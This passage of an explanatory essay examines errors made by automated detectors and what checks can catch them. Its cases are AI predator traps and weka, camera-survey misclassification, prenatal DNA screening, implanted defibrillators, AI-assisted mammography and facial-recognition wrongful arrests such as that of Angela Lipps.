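| Net yearly growth of weka | +1% | +1.5% | −1.9% |

The better trap turns slow growth into decline, although its error rate on weka is still 1%. The decline continues as weka become rare, because each remaining bird meets open traps just as often. With these numbers, traps that were always open would be safe for the population only if their error rate were below 0.5%. Open traps also kill a larger share of the remaining rats, which may help explain why the change in Godsoe and Postlethwaite's model is so sudden.

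The journal article on the model, *When does management using artificial intelligence lead to unintended consequences?* (2026), attributes the difficulty to rats breeding faster than weka. Trapping intense enough to control rats risks harming weka, which can avoid extinction only if the chance of misidentifying one is extremely low.

This result comes from a model and doesn't show that any real trap has wiped out weka. The feedback also depends on traps staying out after rats have become scarce. A manager who watched both populations could remove the traps in time, but one who watched only the detector's accuracy would see it improving and have no reason to remove them. Godsoe and Postlethwaite similarly conclude that AI cannot be evaluated apart from the ecosystem in which it operates.

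The danger is also greater than falling prevalence alone would create, because each weka's risk of being killed rises in the model.

### Traps that need three identifications

New Zealand conservation groups are already testing traps that identify an animal before killing it. Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* describes the Multi-trap, which identifies animals using image recognition and other sensors. The trap triggers only after it has identified a target species three separate times, each with confidence above a user-set threshold, usually about 95%. It also checks that the animal is in the right position for a humane kill.

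The Multi-trap resets itself, and its developer reports that one trap has killed several rats and possums within hours. Self-resetting largely removes the feedback in the model, but a trap that resets at once is nearly always open, so weka face close to the highest risk from the first night. Their safety then depends almost entirely on a very low error rate.

The evidence on that rate is encouraging but limited. On Waiheke, an island near Auckland, the traps collected data on weka and other local wildlife for several months without triggering. Frank Lepera, who runs the stoat operations there, says that even during this training period the trap never identified a weka or other non-target animal as a target. He does not say how many visits the animals made. Even 300 visits by weka without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, the rate that proved fatal in the model.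 Requiring three identifications should remove some chance errors, but the software may misidentify the same bird in the same way all three times.

Waiheke is also a hard test for any detector because nearly all the animals that approach a Multi-trap there will be non-targets. The island already has about 1,800 conventional traps, and its managers want the Multi-trap for the last few stoats, which have learned to avoid wooden boxes.

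Another trap, the AT520-AI, arms itself when it identifies a target with 80% certainty. The whole trap can also lock for a set period to protect weka and kea, which are inquisitive mountain parrots. Before using it near kea, a project at Te Kinga on the South Island monitored unarmed traps with trail cameras for a year. Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain* reports that there were no interactions. This suggests that kea will seldom approach the traps at that site, but it is not evidence that the AI can recognise a kea, because no kea interacted with the traps.

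New Zealand's Department of Conservation (DOC) began setting up its first network of AI traps in March 2026, around the huts on the Heaphy Track, a popular walking route. The traps save labour because they need a visit only once a year, while existing types need one every month or every four months (DOC, 2026). But if a lens gets dirty or a sensor slips the day after a visit, the trap could make errors for nearly a year before anyone looks at it.

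### Wrong labels in the surveys behind control decisions

Managers often use automatic camera surveys to decide where to trap or poison animals and to judge whether a campaign has worked. Wayne's team used such surveys to choose sites for their Felixers and to measure the devices' effect. One experienced observer classified every photo in the team's main surveys, but many projects now use software to do this.

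Ecologists usually use camera surveys to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. A camera may fail to photograph an animal that lives nearby, so they survey each site repeatedly and use the pattern of detections to estimate how often they miss a species that is there. The standard model corrects for these misses but treats every detection as correct, so one wrong label makes a site without the species count as occupied.

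Small errors build up quickly. Suppose cats live at 20 of 100 sites and the cameras find them at all 20. If software wrongly reports a cat at each empty site on 2% of nights, then over 30 nights it will report at least one false cat at about 45% of the 80 empty sites. The survey will record cats at about 56 sites instead of 20. The model may then raise the estimate further, because a few scattered detections look like a species that is present but hard to photograph.

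Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, measured such effects with 51,588 expert-labelled images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain. They compared two neural networks with volunteers on a public website. The networks found more of the wild boar, badgers, rabbits and hares in the images. But occupancy estimates based on the networks' labels were generally further from the expert-based estimates than those based on the volunteers' labels. The size and direction of the error varied across the park, especially for rarer animals such as rabbits and hares, so no single correction factor would have fixed it.

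The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the networks. The researchers set one network's confidence threshold to the lowest value the software allowed, and the other's was about as low, which favours finding animals over avoiding false labels. The volunteers could also mark a picture as unrecognisable, and pictures without a majority answer got no label. The network the researchers trained themselves had no such option.

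In a separate simulation, Santoro and colleagues varied the true occupancy, the chance of detecting an animal and the quality of the labels. Precision (PPV) had the strongest influence on the accuracy of the estimates. Animals that were easier to detect caused no difficulty and sometimes improved the estimates when precision was high, but they made the estimates worse when it was low. This is probably because, if a fixed share of labels is wrong, more detections also mean more wrong labels, some of them at empty sites. Better cameras could therefore make a survey less accurate if the classifier stays the same.

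The most direct remedy is for a person to check the pictures that the software labels as cats, which is far less work than checking all of them. Without this check, a manager can also misjudge from the survey whether poisoning has worked. In the example with 100 sites, killing every cat would reduce the number of sites with recorded cats only from about 56 to about 45. The manager would probably conclude that most cats had survived and order more poison.

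## Medical cases: screening results, heart devices and tumour detection

A ranger can check a camera's label by looking at the photograph, while a doctor who doubts a screening result can often order a different kind of test that uses evidence the detector did not have. The harm from a wrong medical label depends largely on whether such a test exists, what it can confirm or rule out, and how long the patient can wait for it.

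| Detector | Irreversible act | Confirming test | What the test leaves open | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenatal blood screening | Ending a pregnancy | Amniocentesis | How severely the child would be affected | Weeks |
| Implanted defibrillator | An electric shock to the heart | None, apart from watching more heartbeats | Whether the rhythm would have stopped by itself | Seconds, sometimes a minute |
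| AI in breast screening | Removing a tumour or a breast | Biopsy | Whether the cancer would ever have done harm | Weeks |

### Prenatal blood screening

A pregnant woman's blood contains short fragments of DNA. Most are her own, but typically about a tenth come from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus. In the most common form of the test, a laboratory reads millions of fragments and works out which chromosome each one came from. Software then checks whether any chromosome has supplied too many or too few fragments. This basic version uses a statistical rule rather than machine learning.

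Chromosome 21 supplies roughly 1.3% of the fragments. In Down syndrome the fetus has three copies of it instead of two, so the placenta's contribution from that chromosome is half as large again. If a share f of all fragments comes from the placenta, the count for chromosome 21 is multiplied by

(1 − f) + 1.5f = 1 + f/2

When f is 10%, the count rises by 5%, so 10 million fragments include about 136,500 from chromosome 21 instead of 130,000. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of about 360 (the square root of 130,000), so the extra 6,500 fragments are about 18 standard deviations. Laboratories commonly call a result high-risk when it is more than 3 standard deviations from the normal value. Real samples vary more than chance predicts, but the result is still well beyond that threshold.

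A microdeletion, a small missing piece of one chromosome, is much harder to see. The one behind most cases of DiGeorge syndrome removes about 3 million of the genome's 3 billion letters. That stretch normally supplies about 10,000 of the 10 million fragments, with a standard deviation of 100. If f is 10%, the deletion lowers the count by 500, or 5 standard deviations. If f is only 4%, it lowers the count by 200, which is below the threshold, while Down syndrome would still stand out by 7 standard deviations. (Some laboratories read extra fragments from the regions of interest or compare genetic variants, which helps.)

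Microdeletions are also rarer, which lowers the PPV even if the test is equally accurate for every condition. Suppose a test finds every affected fetus and wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 of the others. Among a million pregnancies, it would give these results:

| Share of pregnancies affected | Correct positive results | Wrong positive results | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 250 | 200 | 56% |
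| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 200 | 9% |

The published figures follow this pattern. In *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarised 13 studies of more than 10,000 people. The PPV was about 90% for Down syndrome and between 2% and 30% for microdeletions. DiGeorge syndrome had the 30% figure, but the table gives 56% for a condition with its usual estimated frequency of about 1 in 4,000 births. The test is therefore probably less accurate for DiGeorge syndrome than for Down syndrome, as the fragment counts suggest.

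The same studies generally found that more than 99.9% of negative results were correct. For rare conditions, this is weak evidence that a test is accurate, because a laboratory that reported every test as negative would do just as well.

The FDA issued its warning in April 2022 because it had learned that some women had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone, though it did not say how many. It also knew of cases in which a screening test had reported an abnormality but a diagnostic test then found a healthy fetus. Many laboratories had advertised their tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate", and the FDA was concerned that they lacked sound evidence for these claims.

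Some false positives come from the placenta. Its cells can carry an abnormality that the fetus doesn't have, so the label can be wrong even when the software has counted correctly. Repeating the blood test would probably give the same wrong answer. Amniocentesis avoids the problem because the laboratory examines the chromosomes in cells that the fetus has shed into the surrounding fluid. The FDA also accepts chorionic villus sampling, which can be done from about the tenth week, whereas amniocentesis usually has to wait until the fifteenth. But chorionic villus sampling uses tissue from the placenta, so it can reproduce an error that began there.

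Both procedures carry a small risk of miscarriage. If that risk is 1 in 500 and 1,000 women with a positive result for Down syndrome all had amniocentesis, about 2 would miscarry because of it, and about 100 would learn that the fetus didn't have the condition. Among 1,000 women with a positive result for DiGeorge syndrome, about 700 would learn that the fetus didn't have it. The test is clearly worth having for anyone who would end the pregnancy if the result were right, but a woman who would continue the pregnancy either way may reasonably refuse it. Waiting also has drawbacks, since a later termination is harder on the patient, and in some places the legal limit may pass before the result arrives.

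Amniocentesis can show whether the fetus has the deletion, but not how it would affect the child's life. The effects of DiGeorge syndrome range from mild learning difficulties to severe heart defects, and a correct label does not distinguish between them.

In 2022 the FDA had not authorised any of these tests. Laboratories sold them as tests of their own design, a category the agency had mostly left unregulated since 1976. The FDA adopted a rule in 2024 to bring such tests under its review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. The agency withdrew the rule that September, which left the older policy in place. The main American society of obstetricians did not recommend screening for microdeletions at the time of the warning, but laboratories could still sell the test.

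### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An implanted defibrillator has no time for a second test, so its fixed rules both label the rhythm and trigger the shock.

A wire in or near the heart picks up its electrical signal, and the device measures the time between beats. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the default setting for one recent model, whose wire runs under the breastbone. This model detects a dangerous rhythm when 30 of 40 intervals are shorter than 320 milliseconds, a rate above about 188 beats a minute. At that rate, 30 beats take just under ten seconds. The device also checks the shape and regularity of the signal to exclude fast but harmless rhythms. Many devices first try to interrupt the rhythm with a painless burst of rapid pacing, and shock only if that fails.

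A detector of this kind can make two kinds of error. It may measure the heart rate correctly but attribute it to the wrong cause, because a disturbance in the upper chambers can drive the heart as fast as a lethal rhythm in the lower ones. It may also count too many beats. Each heartbeat begins with a small electrical wave in the upper chambers, and if the device counts that wave as a separate beat, it records a rate of 100 beats a minute as 200. Signals from outside the heart, such as those from chest muscles, can also raise the count.

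Any shock to a conscious patient hurts, and many patients find it traumatic. It's less clear how often a wrong shock shortens a life. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, a review of these devices' complications, cites a trial in which patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die. The underlying illness probably explains part of the difference. The review also describes a comparison in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disturbance of the heart's upper chambers, were associated with a worse prognosis, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. This suggests that the electricity itself doesn't cause most of the harm, since shocks from a faulty wire would otherwise be just as dangerous.

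### MADIT-RIT and the value of waiting

A randomised trial gives better evidence on this point than comparisons between patients who were and weren't shocked. In MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, 1,500 patients received defibrillators randomly assigned to one of three programmes. Doctors implanted the devices as a precaution because all the patients were at risk of a lethal rhythm. The table, based on the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014), shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before treatment.

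| Programme | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The delayed programme follows the same logic as the earlier formula for waiting. A very fast rhythm stops the circulation within seconds, so the device acts almost at once. A patient can often tolerate a slower rhythm for a minute, and many slower rhythms end within that time.

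An independent panel judged whether each treatment was appropriate. With about 500 patients in each group, the numbers who received each kind were:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate shock | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| Inappropriate pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Appropriate pacing | 111 | 38 | 20 |

Compared with the conventional programme, the rate of first inappropriate treatment fell by 79% in the high-rate group and 76% in the delayed group. The death rate was 55% lower in the high-rate group, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 76% lower. In the delayed group it was 44% lower, but the interval just included no difference. Fainting, the most obvious danger of waiting, was not significantly more common under either programme, but the trial was too small to rule out a large increase. The interval for the high-rate group ran from 29% less fainting to nearly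 two and a half times as much.

The bottom row of the table is the most surprising. The delayed programme cut *appropriate* pacing by more than 80%, while appropriate shocks did not differ significantly among the groups. Under the conventional programme, the device had correctly identified dangerous kinds of rhythm but unnecessarily treated many that would have stopped without help.

The delayed programme looks worse than the conventional one when judged by PPV, although its patients received far less needless treatment and may have been less likely to die. If a patient who had both appropriate and inappropriate pacing counts once under each, 52% of pacing was appropriate in the conventional group (111 of 215) and 44% in the delayed group (20 of 45).

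The reason deaths fell is uncertain. The number of patients who received inappropriate shocks differed by fewer than 20 between the groups, which seems too few to explain the fall. The difference in pacing was much larger, and the American College of Cardiology suggests that inappropriate pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought, but the trial was not designed to test this. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later re-examined the data in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the cause was still unclear. Boston Scientific, which makes the devices, paid for the original trial, though it's hard to see how that would favour one defibrillator setting over another.

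In an editorial on the results, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised, as a general rule, "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" and accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, Stuart reported in *AHA*. Certainty is the wrong standard for a shock that may save a life. If a needless shock does a fiftieth as much harm as a needed shock does good, a device with no time to wait should shock once the probability that the shock is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The better argument for MADIT-RIT's settings is that, at slower heart rates, waiting a few more seconds does little harm and resolves much of the uncertainty about whether a shock is needed.

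Checking more heartbeats can show whether a rhythm persists. But the signals from those beats reach the heart device through the same wire, so they won't reveal faults in how the device senses the heart, which are still common.

### Recent rates of wrong shocks

Boersma and colleagues followed patients who received the defibrillator with a wire under the breastbone between 2023 and 2025. Within a year, 7.1% of patients had at least one inappropriate shock and 5.9% had at least one appropriate shock. Medtronic makes the device and employs several of the authors.

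Among the 74 episodes with inappropriate shocks, signals from outside the heart caused 41% and miscounted waves from the upper chambers caused 31%. Fast rhythms from the upper chambers caused most of the rest. Three patients had the whole system removed because of inappropriate shocks. Shocks ended all 61 separate dangerous episodes for which they were appropriate. Under the ordinary threshold, most patients at high risk would accept that trade-off.

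The makers had added a filter meant to stop the device miscounting those waves, and the yearly rate of inappropriate shocks was 2.7 percentage points lower than the 9.8% in an earlier trial. The filter may explain only a small part of the drop, since the rate of shocks caused by miscounting fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%. Boersma and colleagues mention the doctors' growing experience and the choice of patients as other possible reasons.

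Rates for other designs overlap. Registries of defibrillators with a wire just under the skin report 6.7% to 8.7% a year, and trials of the newest such model report 2.4% to 8.5%. Modern trials of the conventional type, which has a wire running through a vein into the heart, report about 2.5% to 5%. The patients differ too much between studies to rank the designs fairly.

The Jewel is a wearable device that sticks to the chest, approved by the FDA in April 2025 for adults who can't have an implant or refuse one. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), a machine-learning model labels each few seconds of the heart's signal as shockable or not, and an alarm sounds after a set number of shockable segments in a row. The device continues analysing the rhythm, waits a further 8 seconds, and then shocks unless the patient presses a button to delay it.

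The button is a good example of confirmation because pressing it shows that the patient is awake, which is information the model doesn't have. A patient whose circulation has failed soon loses consciousness, so someone awake enough to press the button probably doesn't need the shock yet. The button works only if the wearer hears and understands the alarm. Medtec China's *Element Science Shares Positive Study Results for Its Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator* gives the maker's figure of 0.36 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months, or about 4 per 100 patients a year. This counts shocks delivered rather than the model's wrong labels, so it doesn't separate the effect of machine learning from the effect of patients pressing the button.

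### AI in breast screening: the MASAI trial

Breast screening allows more time and has a much better confirming test. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. If they suspect cancer, they recall her for more images and, where needed, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue with a needle for a pathologist to examine.

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the work of reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial deep-learning system. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For examinations with higher scores, the system also marked suspicious spots on the images.

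The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026).

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
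| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists had to reject many of the AI's warnings to achieve this. It gave its top score to about 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. Even among the 1.2% of examinations that it flagged as extra-high risk, which readers had instructions to recall unless the finding was obviously false, they recalled only 39%. (Radiologists can also follow wrong suggestions, as later evidence will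 show.)

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", a stronger claim than the result supports. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

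Other, non-randomised programmes have reported similar gains. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and the false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to figures collected in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports changes in recalls ranging from a 21% fall to a 13% rise across programmes. It attributes the differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, which seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

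### What a biopsy cannot settle

After a recall, further images clear many women, and a biopsy clears most of the other false positives. In a large German study cited by *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, 59% of biopsies found cancer in women screened without AI and 65% in those screened with it. Women whose biopsies found no cancer still went through an anxious wait and a needle procedure, but the biopsy generally spared them an operation. A recall with a PPV of 30.5% would be a very poor reason to operate without a biopsy.

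Overdiagnosis, a different error, is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, perhaps because it grew very slowly or because the woman would have died of something else first. The AI's label is right and the biopsy confirms it, but the treatment does only harm. A pathologist can identify the cells and estimate how aggressive they look, but can't tell what the tumour would have done over the next twenty years. Since nearly everyone who is diagnosed is treated, nobody finds out afterwards whether the tumour would have caused harm.

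Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis from whole groups. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the number of diagnoses in an unscreened group should catch up over the years as tumours start to cause symptoms. A gap that never closes is a sign of overdiagnosis. MASAI compared two kinds of screening, so it could at most show whether AI adds to existing overdiagnosis.

So far its results fit more than one explanation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93), which leaves about 65 extra diagnoses. Some of these cancers would have been found at the next screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. If AI only led to earlier diagnosis, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in that group.

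The types of cancer give some hints about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues count 53 extra invasive cancers and 23 extra in situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. They stress that AI found no more low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ, the kind that most often raises concern about overdiagnosis. Of the 21 additional ductal carcinomas in situ, 12 were high-grade and 9 intermediate. But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade 1, the slowest-growing, which rose from 67 to 100 and accounted for 33 of the 53 extra cases.

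Most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets this as a sign of genuine benefit. That conclusion seems premature, because overdiagnosis would produce small tumours that had not spread, just as early detection of dangerous cancers would. The number of tumours larger than 2 cm is better evidence for a benefit. Counting those found at screening and in the interval, there were 82 in the AI group and 96 in the other, a difference that suggests a benefit but could easily be chance.

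Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, because a harmless cancer counts as a correct detection. Higher sensitivity alone therefore can't show that more women benefit. If all 65 extra diagnoses in the AI group were harmless, excluding them would lower its sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9%. The true number of harmless cancers among them is unknown but probably well below 65.

A less drastic response may help a woman in this position, though more certainty about the diagnosis does not. If a low-risk tumour can safely be watched for a while, doctors can learn from its growth what the biopsy could not tell them, much as they could learn from the delayed programme whether a fast heart rhythm would stop. Waiting carries the same danger here, since some of the tumours will turn out to be harmful.

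### Images that no human reads

The opposite error is a cancer that the detector labels normal. In MASAI at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if software cleared images alone. That step is tempting because about 70% of examinations score 7 or less. In Europe, software called ChestLink has been approved since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

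A wrong recall leads to a biopsy within weeks, but a woman who is wrongly cleared has no further test until her next screening in 18 months to two years, unless symptoms bring her back sooner. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

Several studies have re-examined the earlier images of women with interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed 119 such cases from Switzerland. Knowing that cancer was there, they could see signs of it in 37 cases (31%). The other 82 showed nothing even in hindsight, so another reader would not have helped. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers on layered X-rays, an AI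 system marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. It had apparently scored the remaining 19 as low-risk and would have cleared them if working alone.

These studies can't show how many additional cancers autonomous clearance would miss. Radiologists had already passed every image, so the samples contain only cancers that people missed too. The additional misses would be cancers that the AI scores as low-risk but a radiologist would have caught, and these don't become interval cases while radiologists are still reading the images. Even the count from MASAI's low-scoring group may be too low, because its radiologists could see the score as they read, and the trial's designers hoped that a low score would make them less likely to recall women.

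Developers often quote the share of cleared images that are normal. As with prenatal screening, this figure is high for almost any system. In MASAI's AI group, clearing every woman would have given 99.2%. The number of cancers among the cleared images is more informative, and a programme could estimate it by running the software in shadow mode and having radiologists read the low-scoring images without seeing the scores.

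Such a test needs to be large. About 37,000 of the women in MASAI's AI group would have had scores of 7 or less. If radiologists read a random 10,000 of those examinations and found no cancer, the 95% upper limit by the rule of three would still be 3 cancers per 10,000, or about 11 among all 37,000. That limit covers only cancers a radiologist can see. Cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists can see would still appear later as interval cancers.

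## Security cases: face matches and weapon alerts

The face searches and the gun detector described here all use machine learning. Police often check a face match by showing the person's photo to a witness. The witness judges whether two faces look alike, which is the same comparison the software made, so a close lookalike can lead to the same error in both. A biopsy is a good check on a mammogram because the pathologist examines tissue, which the X-ray software did not have as input.

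### More faces, closer lookalikes

Many police face searches return the most similar faces on file, whether or not the culprit is among them. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon's lawyers argue that a large database is likely to contain a lookalike. This is one side's pleading, but the chance of a lookalike does rise with the number of faces on file.

Take one surveillance image, and let q be the chance that a random stranger's photo resembles it to some given degree. A database of N strangers then contains N × q such lookalikes on average, and it contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is one in a million:

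| Photos of strangers | Lookalikes expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | almost 100% |

The last row is the size of FACES, a Florida police database of mugshots and driving licence photos, as of 2022. WUSF names it as the system that produced Dillon's match. (Many people appear in it more than once, so the number of different lookalikes would be smaller.)

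A larger database is also more likely to include the culprit, but the additional lookalikes can outweigh that advantage. Suppose the culprit's own photo reaches the same degree of similarity 90% of the time, and the culprit has a 20% chance of being in the smallest database and a 90% chance of being in the largest. About 64% of the close matches from the smallest database are then correct, compared with about 2% from the largest. Raising the required similarity has limited benefit, because the best lookalike among 38.5 million strangers is a far closer match than the best among 100,000.

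The value of q used here is invented, and the real value depends heavily on the image. With a sharp, well-lit photo, q might be one in a billion, and about 95% of close matches from the largest database would then be right.

### How a line-up repeats the match

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's photo among photos of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. The fillers protect an innocent suspect, since a witness who is guessing will usually pick one of them. Dillon's lawyers argue that a face search removes much of this protection. The software picked the suspect for resembling the culprit, while police picked the fillers for resembling the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do.

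Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. A witness looks at six photos and picks somebody 60% of the time. In the first column, police found the suspect through something other than his looks, so if he is innocent, the witness is no more likely to pick him than any one filler.

| | Suspect found by other evidence | Suspect found by face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is the culprit, before the line-up | 20% | 20% |
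| Witness picks him if he is the culprit | 60% | 60% |
| Witness picks him if he is innocent | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that he is the culprit, after the witness picks him | 60% | 23% |

The pick triples the chance in the first case but barely changes it in the second, so an investigator who treats the two picks alike will be badly overconfident about the man found by face search.

A witness who has often seen the culprit may notice a difference that a blurred frame doesn't show, so the lawyers go slightly too far in claiming that a witness's line-up pick "merely repeats" the face match. But some witnesses have never seen the culprit in person. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a shop theft after a face search and a line-up, and the person who picked him had seen only the surveillance video.

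According to the ACLU, witnesses wrongly picked the software's lookalike in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of. In others, an officer compared the photos. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) summarises the ACLU's account of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police jailed in 2021 over bank thefts. Banks posted the suspect's picture to a mailing list for police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The detective who sought the warrant claimed to have confirmed the match by comparing the picture with an older photo of her. EU law requires two people to verify some face matches, but that doesn't solve the problem, because both may be looking at the same two similar faces.

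Confirmation has to come from something other than appearance, such as a phone record, a bank statement or a time card. Such evidence is especially important after a face search because the search ignores where people live. Police already have a reason to connect a bar's regulars with the place, but they have no such reason for a name from a national database.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched Clearview AI, a commercial service with billions of photos copied from the internet. The search returned a social-media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. The police passed the lead to Fargo's detectives.

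West Fargo police had searched with the photo on a fake identity card. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, says his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also sent in surveillance photos. Even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who might not have been the person who used it.

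The dates come mostly from Fargo police, as reported in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) and by CNN's Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*:

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | A judge signs a warrant that allows extradition from any state |
| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She enters a jail in Fargo's county |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn, by their own account, that she is there |
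| 12 December | Prosecutors tell the detective that her lawyer has evidence to clear her |
| 19 December | Police interview her |
| 23 December | Detective, prosecutor and judge agree to dismiss the charges |
| 24 December | She leaves jail |

She spent 163 days in custody, rounded up to six months in her lawsuit. Bank records cleared her by showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She was released 12 days after prosecutors told the detective about the records. By then she had lost her home, car, belongings and dog, according to Prairie Public.

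The face match did not cause all of this delay. Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether Lipps stayed so long in the Tennessee jail because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email telling North Dakota officers of her arrest the day it happened. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to notify his department when someone his officers wanted arrived in jail. An arrest is meant to start a process that soon exposes any mistake, but nobody interviewed Lipps for five months.

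On 15 September 2026, Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck sought the warrant based on an uncorroborated match, presented it as a positive identification, and never checked her travel or bank records. She also says the woman in the surveillance video looked different and lacked her neck tattoo. No court has ruled on these claims.

FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports a further allegation that a West Fargo investigator reviewed the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. West Fargo police confirmed part of this to CNN, saying they had sent prosecutors no charges against Lipps and lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. The claim that they held back because nothing corroborated the match comes from the lawsuit.

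The city and Heck deny breaking the law. In their answer to the lawsuit, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further. They say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods, and that any fault lies with Lipps or parties outside the city's control. They also claim qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. But they concede that Fargo's police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it. CNN could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the thefts.

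In March 2026, Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also disputed reports that police had left her stranded on Christmas Eve, saying a detective had offered her a hotel room and help with a ride home.

His department issued new rules the next day. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats a match as only a lead and requires officers to record how many leads a search produced and what else they did to establish identity. The examples include bank records, which would have cleared Lipps. A supervisor must review the evidence before the case goes to a prosecutor. The rules also bar officers from using other police forces' systems, which may prevent another misunderstanding about which image somebody searched with. But the software gave both forces the same lead,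 and only one sought a warrant.

### Evidence against a match

In Dillon's case, an officer took phone photos of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance footage, with the man's face turned away and partly in shadow. The ACLU believes that these photos, rather than a copy of the video, were used in the search that produced the "93% match". It also alleges that police had collected evidence in Dillon's favour and left it out of the warrant application.

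The restaurant's manager told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. O'Connell requested a search of licence plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. Dillon told him by phone that he had never been to the town and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the ACLU, the judge who signed the warrant was told none of this. She read that the manager had picked Dillon from a line-up, but not that the manager had been busy with other duties and missed much of the incident.

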